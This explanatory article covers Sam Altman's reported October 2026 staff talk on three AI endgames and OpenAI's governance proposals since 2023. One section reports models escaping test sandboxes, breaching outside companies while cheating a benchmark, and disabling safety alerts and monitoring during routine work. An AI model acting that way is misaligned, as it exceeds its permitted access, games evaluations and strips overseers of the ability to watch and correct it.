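# Sam Altman's October 2026 support for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA

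## What did Altman tell OpenAI's staff in October 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In mid-October 2026, he described to its employees three proposals for how the race to build more capable AI might end. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could enforce safety standards on the companies building the most advanced systems, the main laboratories could merge, or a single company could get so far ahead that it shuts out its rivals. Altman seemed to favor the international body.

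The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted civilian nuclear energy and checked that states do not divert it to weapons since 1957. Altman has talked about a similar agency for AI since at least May 2023, when he and two colleagues proposed one in a post for OpenAI.

Outsiders know about the October talk from one article, *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which The Information, a subscription technology news site, published on Monday, October 19. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it to the reporters Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, who wrote that it took place the week before publication.

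Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and much of it comes from chips called GPUs. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in most domains, but American officials began that autumn to use the word for AI in general, which makes some of the news coverage confusing. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same. It matters to the race because a company whose AI does its research might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned on November 30 that the technology could be nearing that point,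 according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

### The three proposals

With an IAEA for AI, companies would keep building frontier models and competing, and an international organization would enforce safety standards on all of them. Every country that develops frontier models would have to take part, which is a large condition. The fullest retelling outside the paywall is in Chinese, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, by 龙 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

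Altman called the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. About ten years ago Hassabis suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954. In Altman's version, the big AI companies would either merge or channel their work through one organization, which would supply new models to the countries cooperating with it. The label is now a little unfair to Hassabis. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talk, points out that in July 2026 he proposed something much milder, a standards body similar to the one that American brokerage firms run for themselves. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

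The single-firm ending was called the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In this ending, one developer reaches RSI first, grows enormously rich from it, and uses the money to cut every other developer off from compute. Altman said the firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". The image comes from a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI would need to do something drastic with it to stop others from building one that destroys the world. His example was "burn all GPUs", which he said in the essay he was not actually recommending but using to convey how much power such an act would take. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局* (2026) observes that Altman's version relies on money instead of the tiny machines that hunt down the chips in Yudkowsky's.

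Yudkowsky has old ties to some of Anthropic's central figures, and some OpenAI employees took the name "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic. That interpretation comes from the employees, or from whoever told The Information about their reaction.

Altman said of the single-firm ending, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He had listed it for completeness. He also said that he wanted people to stay in control of the technology and did not want power over it to end up in too few hands. That counts against a single winner and arguably against a single merged laboratory, since in either case only one place would be building the strongest models.

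Altman also said that the field had come up with too few workable "speed limits" for AI, and that OpenAI would need to decide within the next year which of the proposals to push for. He said that both the agency and the merger would take coordination on a huge scale between companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not risk falling behind its competitors in the meantime.

That last remark is not necessarily a contradiction, though several commentators read it as one. A company can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone and still refuse to slow down alone, because it would lose customers, staff and investors while the others carried on. But a company that never intended to slow down could say the same thing, so outsiders can't tell from the remark which kind of company OpenAI is. A month earlier, Altman had put the priorities differently, maintaining in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the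 burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, had to set the company's pace.

### Why the question was urgent that autumn

Over the preceding months, four companies had disclosed that their own models broke into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the first case, Fortune (2026) reported, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later found a fourth among records the search had missed. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the test instructions had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to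 the real internet. The company had at first described these cases as closer to operational failures. It later judged the models' behavior misaligned, meaning at odds with what their developers intend, because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the exercise recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. In August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed a similar break-in, as Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Google then admitted that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, as Willison (2026) noted on his weblog. Irregular had run that test as well.

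Anthropic argues in its assessment that a model should behave acceptably even when the other layers of defense fail, and its models did not. A skeptic could still blame sloppy test setups for much of this behavior, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own four cases. Its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe, so an inspector who relied on the same tests would presumably have missed it too.

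新智元 says the incidents prompted Altman to raise the subject when he did. It quotes no one saying so, so this may be the writer's inference, but it is plausible. OpenAI had suspended the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed an internal alignment evaluation, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a digest of Altman's POLITICO interview. 龙 writes that the company was working intensively on safety systems for its next major release. On October 3 and October 6, days before the staff meeting, OpenAI models doing routine software work inside the company disabled safety alerts and monitoring that they should have left alone. OpenAI did not publish its report on those two cases until October 20. Washington had also begun to act, and The Information reported the talk alongside the Trump administration's first system for policing the developers of superintelligence.

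### How good the evidence is

No transcript of the meeting is public, and the original article is paywalled, so non-subscribers can read only the headline and a few opening lines. According to those lines, Altman described "three proposals the industry has discussed for how to safely develop AI", so he was surveying other people's ideas as well as his own rather than presenting OpenAI's plans.

Nearly everything else in general circulation comes from retellings of one article, which relies on two unnamed people. The retellings agree on the main points: the three endings, the two nicknames, the leaning toward an agency, the word "terrible" and the refusal to lose ground. Because they share a source, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

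The retellings differ, and the summary at the top of 龙's piece makes stronger claims than the body. In the summary, Altman clearly supports the agency, while in the body he only leans toward it. The summary also has Altman himself hinting at a link between the "Eliezer plan" and Anthropic, which the body attributes to employees' interpretation. Accounts also disagree about when he made the "speed limits" remark. 新智元 places it at the October meeting, while Huxiu reports that he said it to staff on an earlier occasion.

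Later retellings also gave the agency more powers. The News International, a day after the original, described an agency that would audit models before release and independently verify what every frontier laboratory does. A week later, the Colombian outlet Semana's *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, describió los 3 posibles finales* (2026) described one that would review what systems can do before launch and control the resources used to develop them. Huxiu describes inspections that begin once a model crosses a capability threshold. Altman may have said some of this, but these powers look a lot like those in the 2023 post, which called for an authority able to inspect systems, require audits and track compute and energy use. The more careful retellings mention that post right after the agency proposal and label it as background. A hurried writer could easily have attributed its contents to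 Altman's remarks to staff, or guessed what an IAEA for AI would do. Until someone publishes a transcript, it is safest to treat every design detail as unconfirmed.

Altman's public statements from the same weeks give the outline some support. In the POLITICO interview, as Huxiu summarizes it, he said that AI could go wrong through loss of control or through an excessive concentration of power in the name of safety. The unnamed sources attribute the same two worries to him. On October 29 the podcast Cheeky Pint released an interview with him titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. There is therefore little reason to doubt that he rejects the single-firm ending. The evidence that he prefers an agency to a merger is weaker, because it depends on how two listeners interpreted his words.

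### A preference, and what it left open

Even if those listeners heard him correctly, a preference voiced at a staff meeting is much weaker than a company policy. A policy has a text that outsiders can quote back at the company, and usually someone whose job is to carry it out. If OpenAI must choose within a year which proposal to promote, as Altman reportedly said, then it had not chosen one in October. It would be choosing what to lobby for, since no single company can set up an international agency.

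OpenAI's closest written position is more cautious than Altman's reported remarks. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI argued for an eventual international body that "helps coordinate" the leading AI projects to make a catastrophe less likely, which is a much smaller job than enforcing standards. One of the body's purposes would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. In September, Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council and said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Six weeks after the staff meeting, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter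 than people AI can get*). These statements are a better starting point for holding OpenAI to its commitments than the reported remarks, because the company cannot dispute having made them.

Altman's October remarks, as far as they are known, leave out most of the agency's defining features. According to Huxiu's commentator, the talk did not make clear whether the agency could make a company hold back a dangerous model, send staff into laboratories to examine unreleased models, or require independent audits. Membership is nearly as vague. The requirement that every country with frontier developers join leaves open whether other countries would get a vote and what would happen if one of the essential countries stayed out.

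Altman gave some indication of where the thresholds might fall in the POLITICO interview. He wanted limits and testing requirements for frontier models only, and he opposed licensing for models a generation or two behind, even if that led to some bad outcomes. This is a rough starting point for the rules, but it includes no figure for compute or capability that could be written into a legal text, and the threshold would move every time someone released a better model. The retellings attribute nothing to him about who would pay for the agency or what it could do to a company or government that turned its inspectors away.

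## What did OpenAI's leaders propose in 2023?

Altman had been more specific three years earlier about what an international agency would do, mainly in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI published it on May 22, 2023, about six months after launching ChatGPT. The post is under a thousand words long, with one paragraph on the agency, and the three men called it their initial thinking.

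OpenAI's leaders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had defined in a February 2023 essay as AI generally smarter than humans. They compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, where the possible damage is so great that governments can't wait for an accident before making rules. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, that an international authority oversee the strongest systems, and that researchers work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

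### Coordination and a yearly cap

The post describes two ways to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI's capability grows each year. The joint project closely resembles the merger that Altman called the "Demis plan" in 2026, and the cap is an early version of the "speed limits" he said the field still lacked. In 2023 he and his colleagues wanted the agency in addition to whichever form of coordination the world picked.

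An organization like the agency would back up the cap, so its inspectors would presumably check whether developers complied. The post doesn't specify the permitted rate or a unit for measuring it. This is a serious gap because capability has no standard unit. Models improve at different tasks at different speeds, and a test stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right.

In February, OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced efforts might limit the growth of compute instead. Compute is easier to count, but a limit on it becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose a rule lets developers double the compute for their largest training run every year, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result each year. After two years, a developer has four times the compute and needs a quarter as much for the same result, so it can train a model that would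 once have taken sixteen times its original compute. An agency enforcing such a cap would have to repeatedly estimate how fast algorithms were improving, but companies keep much of that work secret.

### What the authority could do

The three men thought the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any effort above a threshold would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on "degrees of deployment and levels of security". The restrictions on security presumably meant that the authority could require a minimum level of protection, for example against theft. The list ends in "etc.", so readers cannot tell what else they had in mind.

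The strongest power on the list is restricting deployment. It would let the authority keep a dangerous model from the public or limit it to a few users, rather than only report the danger after an audit. But the list doesn't explicitly include the power to stop a training run, and a model can do harm before its release. The break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during tests. OpenAI had gone further in February, when it suggested that developers might at some point need independent review before they start training, and called for public standards on when to stop a run. The May post also leaves open who would write the safety standards and, like Altman's 2026 remarks, how membership, funding and penalties would work.

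The threshold could be a level of capability or a level of resources such as compute. Altman had compared the two six days earlier, on May 16, in testimony to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked him what a law should cover. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he considered harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

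The example of manipulation shows how hard the drafting would be. Earlier in the hearing, Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns. A licensing threshold based on that ability might have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but Altman did not think that the models available then needed licenses.

On enforcement, the three wrote only that tracking compute and energy use could help a lot and gave them some hope that the idea was workable. Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. The three did not assign the tracking to the agency. A Reuters report, published by Global News as *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief*, listed it among the things such a body could do. That is a reasonable guess, but national governments could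 do the tracking instead.

They gave their third idea, safety research, two sentences, and called making a superintelligence safe an open research question. The agency would need the answer for its inspections. An inspector can already check how a company guards its models, or whether a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen. But nobody can write a reliable test for a safe superintelligence until researchers know what would make one safe. Until then, passing an inspection would mean only that the developer had followed the best available procedures.

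### The route to an agency

Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put the requirements into effect. The international authority would come last. The post states only the first two steps, but the third follows from the rest of the same paragraph. Quartz wrongly reported that companies would draw up a list of potential requirements for countries to implement, which would have had the industry drafting its own regulation. In the post, companies only start following the rules early, although lawmakers do often copy what an industry already does.

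The order makes some sense because voluntary practice shows which tests work before anyone writes them into law, and a national law then binds the companies that did not volunteer. But a country that acts alone in requiring costly checks may lose ground to others, just as a company that slows down alone may. Senator Dick Durbin observed at the hearing that even a great American agency would have no say over AI from abroad. Altman replied that the United States should lead and act first, but that "to be effective we do need something global". He cited the IAEA as a precedent, admitted that calling for something similar sounded naive, and argued that American power over chips and the companies that need them made the idea workable.

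The post gives no date or triggering event for moving from one step to the next, so a company could sincerely support every step and still be at the voluntary one years later.

### What they wanted to leave alone

The agency would concentrate on existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or harms it beyond recovery. Countries would keep control of other questions, such as what an AI may say. This was sensible, since an agency that also had to settle disputes about speech would have trouble getting the United States and China to join. But leaving these questions to countries is slightly at odds with another passage, in which the three wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

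OpenAI's leaders also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. By that reasoning, the agency would have had nothing to inspect in May 2023, not even OpenAI's own products.

The proposal could look self-serving, since it meant strict rules for products OpenAI had not yet built and light ones for those it was selling. But the strict rules would have applied first to the few leading companies, and Altman told the senators that regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI and Google more than on startups. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules become so burdensome that only big companies can meet them. Exempting smaller developers is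 a decent protection against that, but it also exempts some dangerous work. Altman conceded at the hearing that a smaller model could still do great harm.

### Would stopping take global surveillance?

Near the end of the post, the three explained why OpenAI was building such a risky technology. They expected enormous benefits and thought that trying to stop superintelligence would itself be risky and difficult. They wrote that because the rewards are so large, the cost falls every year and the number of developers is growing quickly, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The Decoder reported that they considered its emergence inevitable, though they did not use that word and instead called it an inherent part of the technological path.

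The agency they proposed would need much of the same surveillance, which undermines this argument. Enforcing a ban above some level and inspecting every project above it both require finding all those projects, anywhere in the world. If inspectors can find them by tracking compute and energy, so can whoever enforces a ban set at the same level. If they can't, a reckless developer can avoid the inspectors too. The yearly cap has the same problem, because a cap of zero is a ban on going any further.

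Both become weaker as dangerous capabilities take less compute. If the compute needed for one such capability halved every year, it would fall to one thirty-second of its original level in five years, and an agency would have to lower its compute threshold by the same factor to keep catching that capability. Its inspectors might begin with a few giant data centers and end up watching a large number of ordinary ones, which would start to look like the regime the three men were warning about.

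The agency has some advantages over a ban. Developers who accept inspection can keep building and selling, so fewer of them have a reason to hide. One evader may also do less damage to an inspection system than to a ban, as long as the inspected companies stay ahead and can help defend against whatever the evader builds. This is less reassuring if one unsafe superintelligence could do a great deal of harm, as the post's case for an agency assumes.

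A halt at the frontier also would not require watching everybody at first, although the phrase "global surveillance" suggests it would. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a relatively small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that having few to watch was a benefit. Six days later, he based his argument on the rapidly growing number of developers. He could have been right about both the frontier and the wider field, but a temporary halt would need to cover only the frontier.

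The argument is much stronger against a permanent ban, which would have to hold for decades as costs fell. OpenAI had been clearer about this in February, when it rejected stopping development "forever". The post gives a fair reason to doubt that a ban would last, but little reason to think that a pause of a few years would be harder to police than the agency.

### Congress, Abu Dhabi and the UN

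The agency that Altman described to the Senate was mainly American. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. The post does not list the power to revoke a license, though its exemption for smaller developers implies that larger ones would need a license.

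Press accounts soon blended the two proposals. The Decoder said that the post repeated a call OpenAI had made at the hearing for an IAEA-like regulator, and Associated Press (2023) reported that Altman would prefer an international regulator. But when Lindsey Graham said at the hearing that no arrangement would be right without dealing with China, Altman answered that it did not have to be a world organization, as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He counted the IAEA among the regulators that had had failures.

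Altman then repeated the comparison on a trip abroad. In one week of June he visited Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and India and South Korea were next, according to The National (2023). In Abu Dhabi on June 6, he called the IAEA "a model" of the world agreeing to put guardrails on a very dangerous technology, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). He said AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". The quoted remarks don't mention audits or thresholds, and by then the IAEA had become shorthand for international cooperation in general. Three days later, Stewart (2023) was among the specialists objecting, arguing in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that the nuclear model was a poor fit.

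The idea got its most prominent support on June 12, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*. The remark is missing from his prepared text, which the UN published as *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), so he was probably answering a question. He liked that the IAEA had expertise and some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Because fixed rules for AI would soon be out of date, he wanted a permanent process for producing soft law, meaning norms and codes of conduct that are not legally binding. Such a process would be much weaker than an authority that can keep a model off the market. He also pointed out that only the UN's member states could create an IAEA-style agency.

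On July 18, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, Guterres (2023) added two more possible models in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. These were the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not regulate. He also said AI would be hard to govern because the public already had access to powerful models, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". The ease of moving AI tools limits what OpenAI could expect from tracking compute and energy. An agency can count the chips and electricity a company uses to train a model, but the finished model is a set of files, and someone who steals a copy does not need to repeat the training.

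## How has OpenAI's position changed since 2023, and has its conduct matched it?

OpenAI moved away from its 2023 proposal and later returned to part of it. By 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval for AI would be disastrous. In 2026, as OpenAI's models improved and began to cause serious incidents, he and his colleagues again called for an international body. But most of their written proposals would not let that body stop a developer from releasing a model.

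### Winning the race, 2024 and 2025

In a July 2024 op-ed for The Washington Post, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would control AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would control it and use it to entrench their power. He wrote that there was "no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He wanted an American-led coalition to protect its lead with better security, build many more data centers and power plants, set rules for AI exports and foreign investment, and help the world agree on norms. He named ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, as a possible model for setting those norms, so the IAEA was now one model among several.

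In 2023, Altman treated superintelligence as dangerous whoever built it, so inspections would have been as necessary in San Francisco as in Beijing. In 2024, he stressed the danger that the wrong country would win the race to build it. Both worries can be reasonable at once, but they lead to different policies, because a coalition trying to stay ahead will be reluctant to accept a limit on its own speed.

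At a hearing in May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be to America's chances in the AI race. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had asked another Senate panel for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, which is a system of prior approval. Cruz's wording invited the answer, and Altman might still have accepted a lighter system for the strongest models, but he did not say so in his reply.

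OpenAI's submissions to the White House that year were also about winning. In March, the company asked for relief from state AI laws for developers that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In October, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned the White House science office of an "electron gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51, so he wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. His main requests covered manufacturing, energy rules, training for workers and national security, but did not include an international agency. This is weak evidence of a change of mind, because a company writing to officials who want to win a race will naturally write about winning it.

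OpenAI took a small step back toward coordination that November. Its *AI progress and recommendations* suggested that frontier laboratories agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race. It compared these to building codes and fire standards. The comparison overstates the proposal, because a building inspector can refuse to let a building open and the proposal included no similar power of enforcement.

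### The agency comes back

Altman revived the nuclear comparison at an AI summit in New Delhi on February 19, 2026. He said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He especially wanted such a body to respond quickly when circumstances changed, but did not mention inspections or audits. He also said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that centralizing the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin. He preferred to share control and accept that some things would go wrong, so that no one thing would "go mega wrong".

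He did not explain how a strong agency would fit that preference. An agency that could keep any model in the world off the market would also concentrate power, and whoever captured the agency would hold that power.

In May, OpenAI backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. Members would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate their policies on high-risk deployments. This was a big change from 2024, when Altman presented the choice as between a democratic coalition and its authoritarian rivals. The proposal is also more realistic if the aim is to stop a race, since the United States can't end a race with China by organizing its allies.

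On June 8, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, published the essay that called for an organization able to help the world slow frontier development. They reasoned that commercial and national competition creates incentives that are "hard to escape". The essay also put an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals, and they expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that people would need such systems to solve alignment. That may be true, but an automated researcher would also speed up the frontier development that they wanted the organization to be able to help slow.

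In the Financial Times on July 1, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. He wrote that the forum could govern the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely.

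The forum could enforce its rules by withholding access to the technology, without inspectors who can shut anything down. That threat would matter to a country that depends on American models, but much less to one that builds its own frontier models. It also does nothing about an American laboratory that breaks the rules at home unless the US government acts. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because outsiders see little of what happens inside the data centers where companies train their models.

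### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, on September 3. A few days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. In a passage reposted on OpenAI's forum as *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that the situation required broader interventions.

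According to AInauten's *An Alien Mind* (2026), a short summary of the essay, he wanted safety commitments like OpenAI's to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. Of OpenAI's statements in 2026, this comes closest to the authority the company described in 2023, though an international body is only one of his possible enforcers.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asked the United States to lead other countries in writing global standards. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would choose whether to give them legal force.

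The standards would cover how to measure progress toward RSI and the amount of research that AI does on its own inside a company, how humans should oversee that research, and how to classify and report incidents. OpenAI wanted to build on the AI safety institutes already set up by ten countries, which included Australia, Kenya and the UK but not China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the US government, would be central to the work.

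*OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Xi Jinping was due at the White House that week. The timing mattered because common definitions of a serious incident would have been useful to both governments at once, whereas a licensing agency would not.

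In a September 23 address to the UN Security Council, Altman called for common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc. Verification goes beyond the voluntary technical standards the paper describes, because it presupposes a commitment. Altman also said that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. This rule would be demanding if someone outside the company judged the case.

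The table sets these versions beside the 2023 post and the October talk.

| Statement | Who leads | Who may join | Inspect or audit | License or restrict deployment | Slow development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI post, May 2023 | Not stated | Covers every project above a threshold | Both | Restricts deployment; implies licenses | Could support a yearly cap on capability growth |
| Washington Post op-ed, July 2024 | United States | Allied democracies | Not reported | Not reported | Aims to stay ahead |
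| New Delhi speech, February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Should respond quickly to change |
| Reported proposal, May 2026 | United States | Leading governments, including China | Not reported | Coordinates policy on high-risk deployments | Not reported |
| Altman and Pachocki essay, June 2026 | Not stated | Leading AI projects | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, when needed |
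| Financial Times op-ed, July 2026 | United States | Nations and companies that follow the rules | Analyzes capabilities and risks | Offers the technology to participants who comply | Discourages unsafe racing |
| Standards paper, September 21, 2026 | United States, through CAISI | Builds on ten countries' safety institutes | Common measurements and incident reports | Ruled out for the standards | Not reported |
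| Security Council speech, September 23, 2026 | Not reported | Countries in general | Countries can verify compliance | Not reported | Companies slow themselves |
| Staff talk, October 2026, as reported | Not reported | Every country with frontier developers | Unconfirmed | Enforces safety standards; powers unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### What OpenAI asked for in Washington

OpenAI's requests to Congress are a better guide to what it would accept, because Congress could grant them. The main document is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026.

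Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, expert staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would evaluate each model and recommend safeguards, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

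If CAISI found that a new model gave real help to someone designing a pathogen, it could recommend a fix, but the developer could publish the finding, disagree with it and release the model the same day. The developer would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but it might keep its government customers. OpenAI wanted to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been evaluated, and this model would have been.

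Other parts of the blueprint are tougher. Large developers would pay for a yearly independent audit, protect unreleased models against theft, report critical incidents and face enforceable consequences for breaking these rules. Outside assessors would also periodically examine both progress toward RSI and the powerful systems that companies use only internally. The 2023 post was vague about these internal systems.

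There is a decent argument for withholding a veto from CAISI at first. A small office with the power to block releases could hold up useful products for months, or let dangerous ones through because it did not understand them. OpenAI argued for several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out in its commentary on OpenAI's text that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, went further eight days after the blueprint. It proposed a testing system modeled on American aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. Anthropic faces much the same commercial pressure as OpenAI, so that pressure can't fully explain why OpenAI didn't propose a veto.

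OpenAI did agree that same week to let the US government review its models before release, under an executive order that made such reviews voluntary, according to Dent (2026).

On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. He referred Congress to the June blueprint, which would require a company to undergo testing but not to follow the resulting advice, so this was not a return to licensing. He added that governments should establish shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and that meeting them should take priority over making models more capable, but he did not say who would order a company to stop.

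The bigger change was in OpenAI's attitude to state legislation. Under the blueprint, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal law existed. In September, Lehane encouraged states to keep legislating until then and endorsed four California bills, which covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and he said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

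### Stages of one plan, or two plans?

A charitable reader can fit all this into the 2023 sequence, in which companies adopt good practices voluntarily, countries then make them compulsory, and an international authority comes last. Inspectors need agreed tests before they can inspect anything, and the September standards would supply them. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argued that American leadership on global standards starts with getting "our own house in order". According to the blueprint, the network of safety institutes could in time develop the methods governments need to judge whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards, which would be an early form of verification.

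The sentence about licenses is also compatible with this if read narrowly. On that reading, OpenAI was describing the standards rather than an agency, and governments could later make the standards binding or create a body to enforce them.

Still, if OpenAI had regarded voluntary standards as the first step toward an agency with enforcement powers, it would probably have said that licenses should come later. Instead, it reassured governments that the standards would not be licenses and named no event that would change this. The blueprint also allowed CAISI to take on new responsibilities as risks grew, but suggested no level of danger at which CAISI should gain the power to withhold approval.

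OpenAI's own forecasts make the plan's lack of dates more serious. In February, Altman thought that by the end of 2028 data centers might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. If he is roughly right, that leaves about two years to write the standards, pass national laws, negotiate a treaty and hire inspectors. Without dates, the plan would probably still be in the first or second of its three stages when superintelligence arrived.

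The two things OpenAI most often asked for in 2026 also conflict unless every developer agrees to slow down. It wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development, and it wanted developers to keep the final decision on releases. If one developer refuses, a government or an international body must be able to overrule it. The 2023 post proposed that power over deployment, and Pachocki's essay seems to accept the need for it, but the September 21 paper does not include it. OpenAI appears to have described two different institutions and committed itself in writing to seeking only the weaker one.

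### Lobbying and political money

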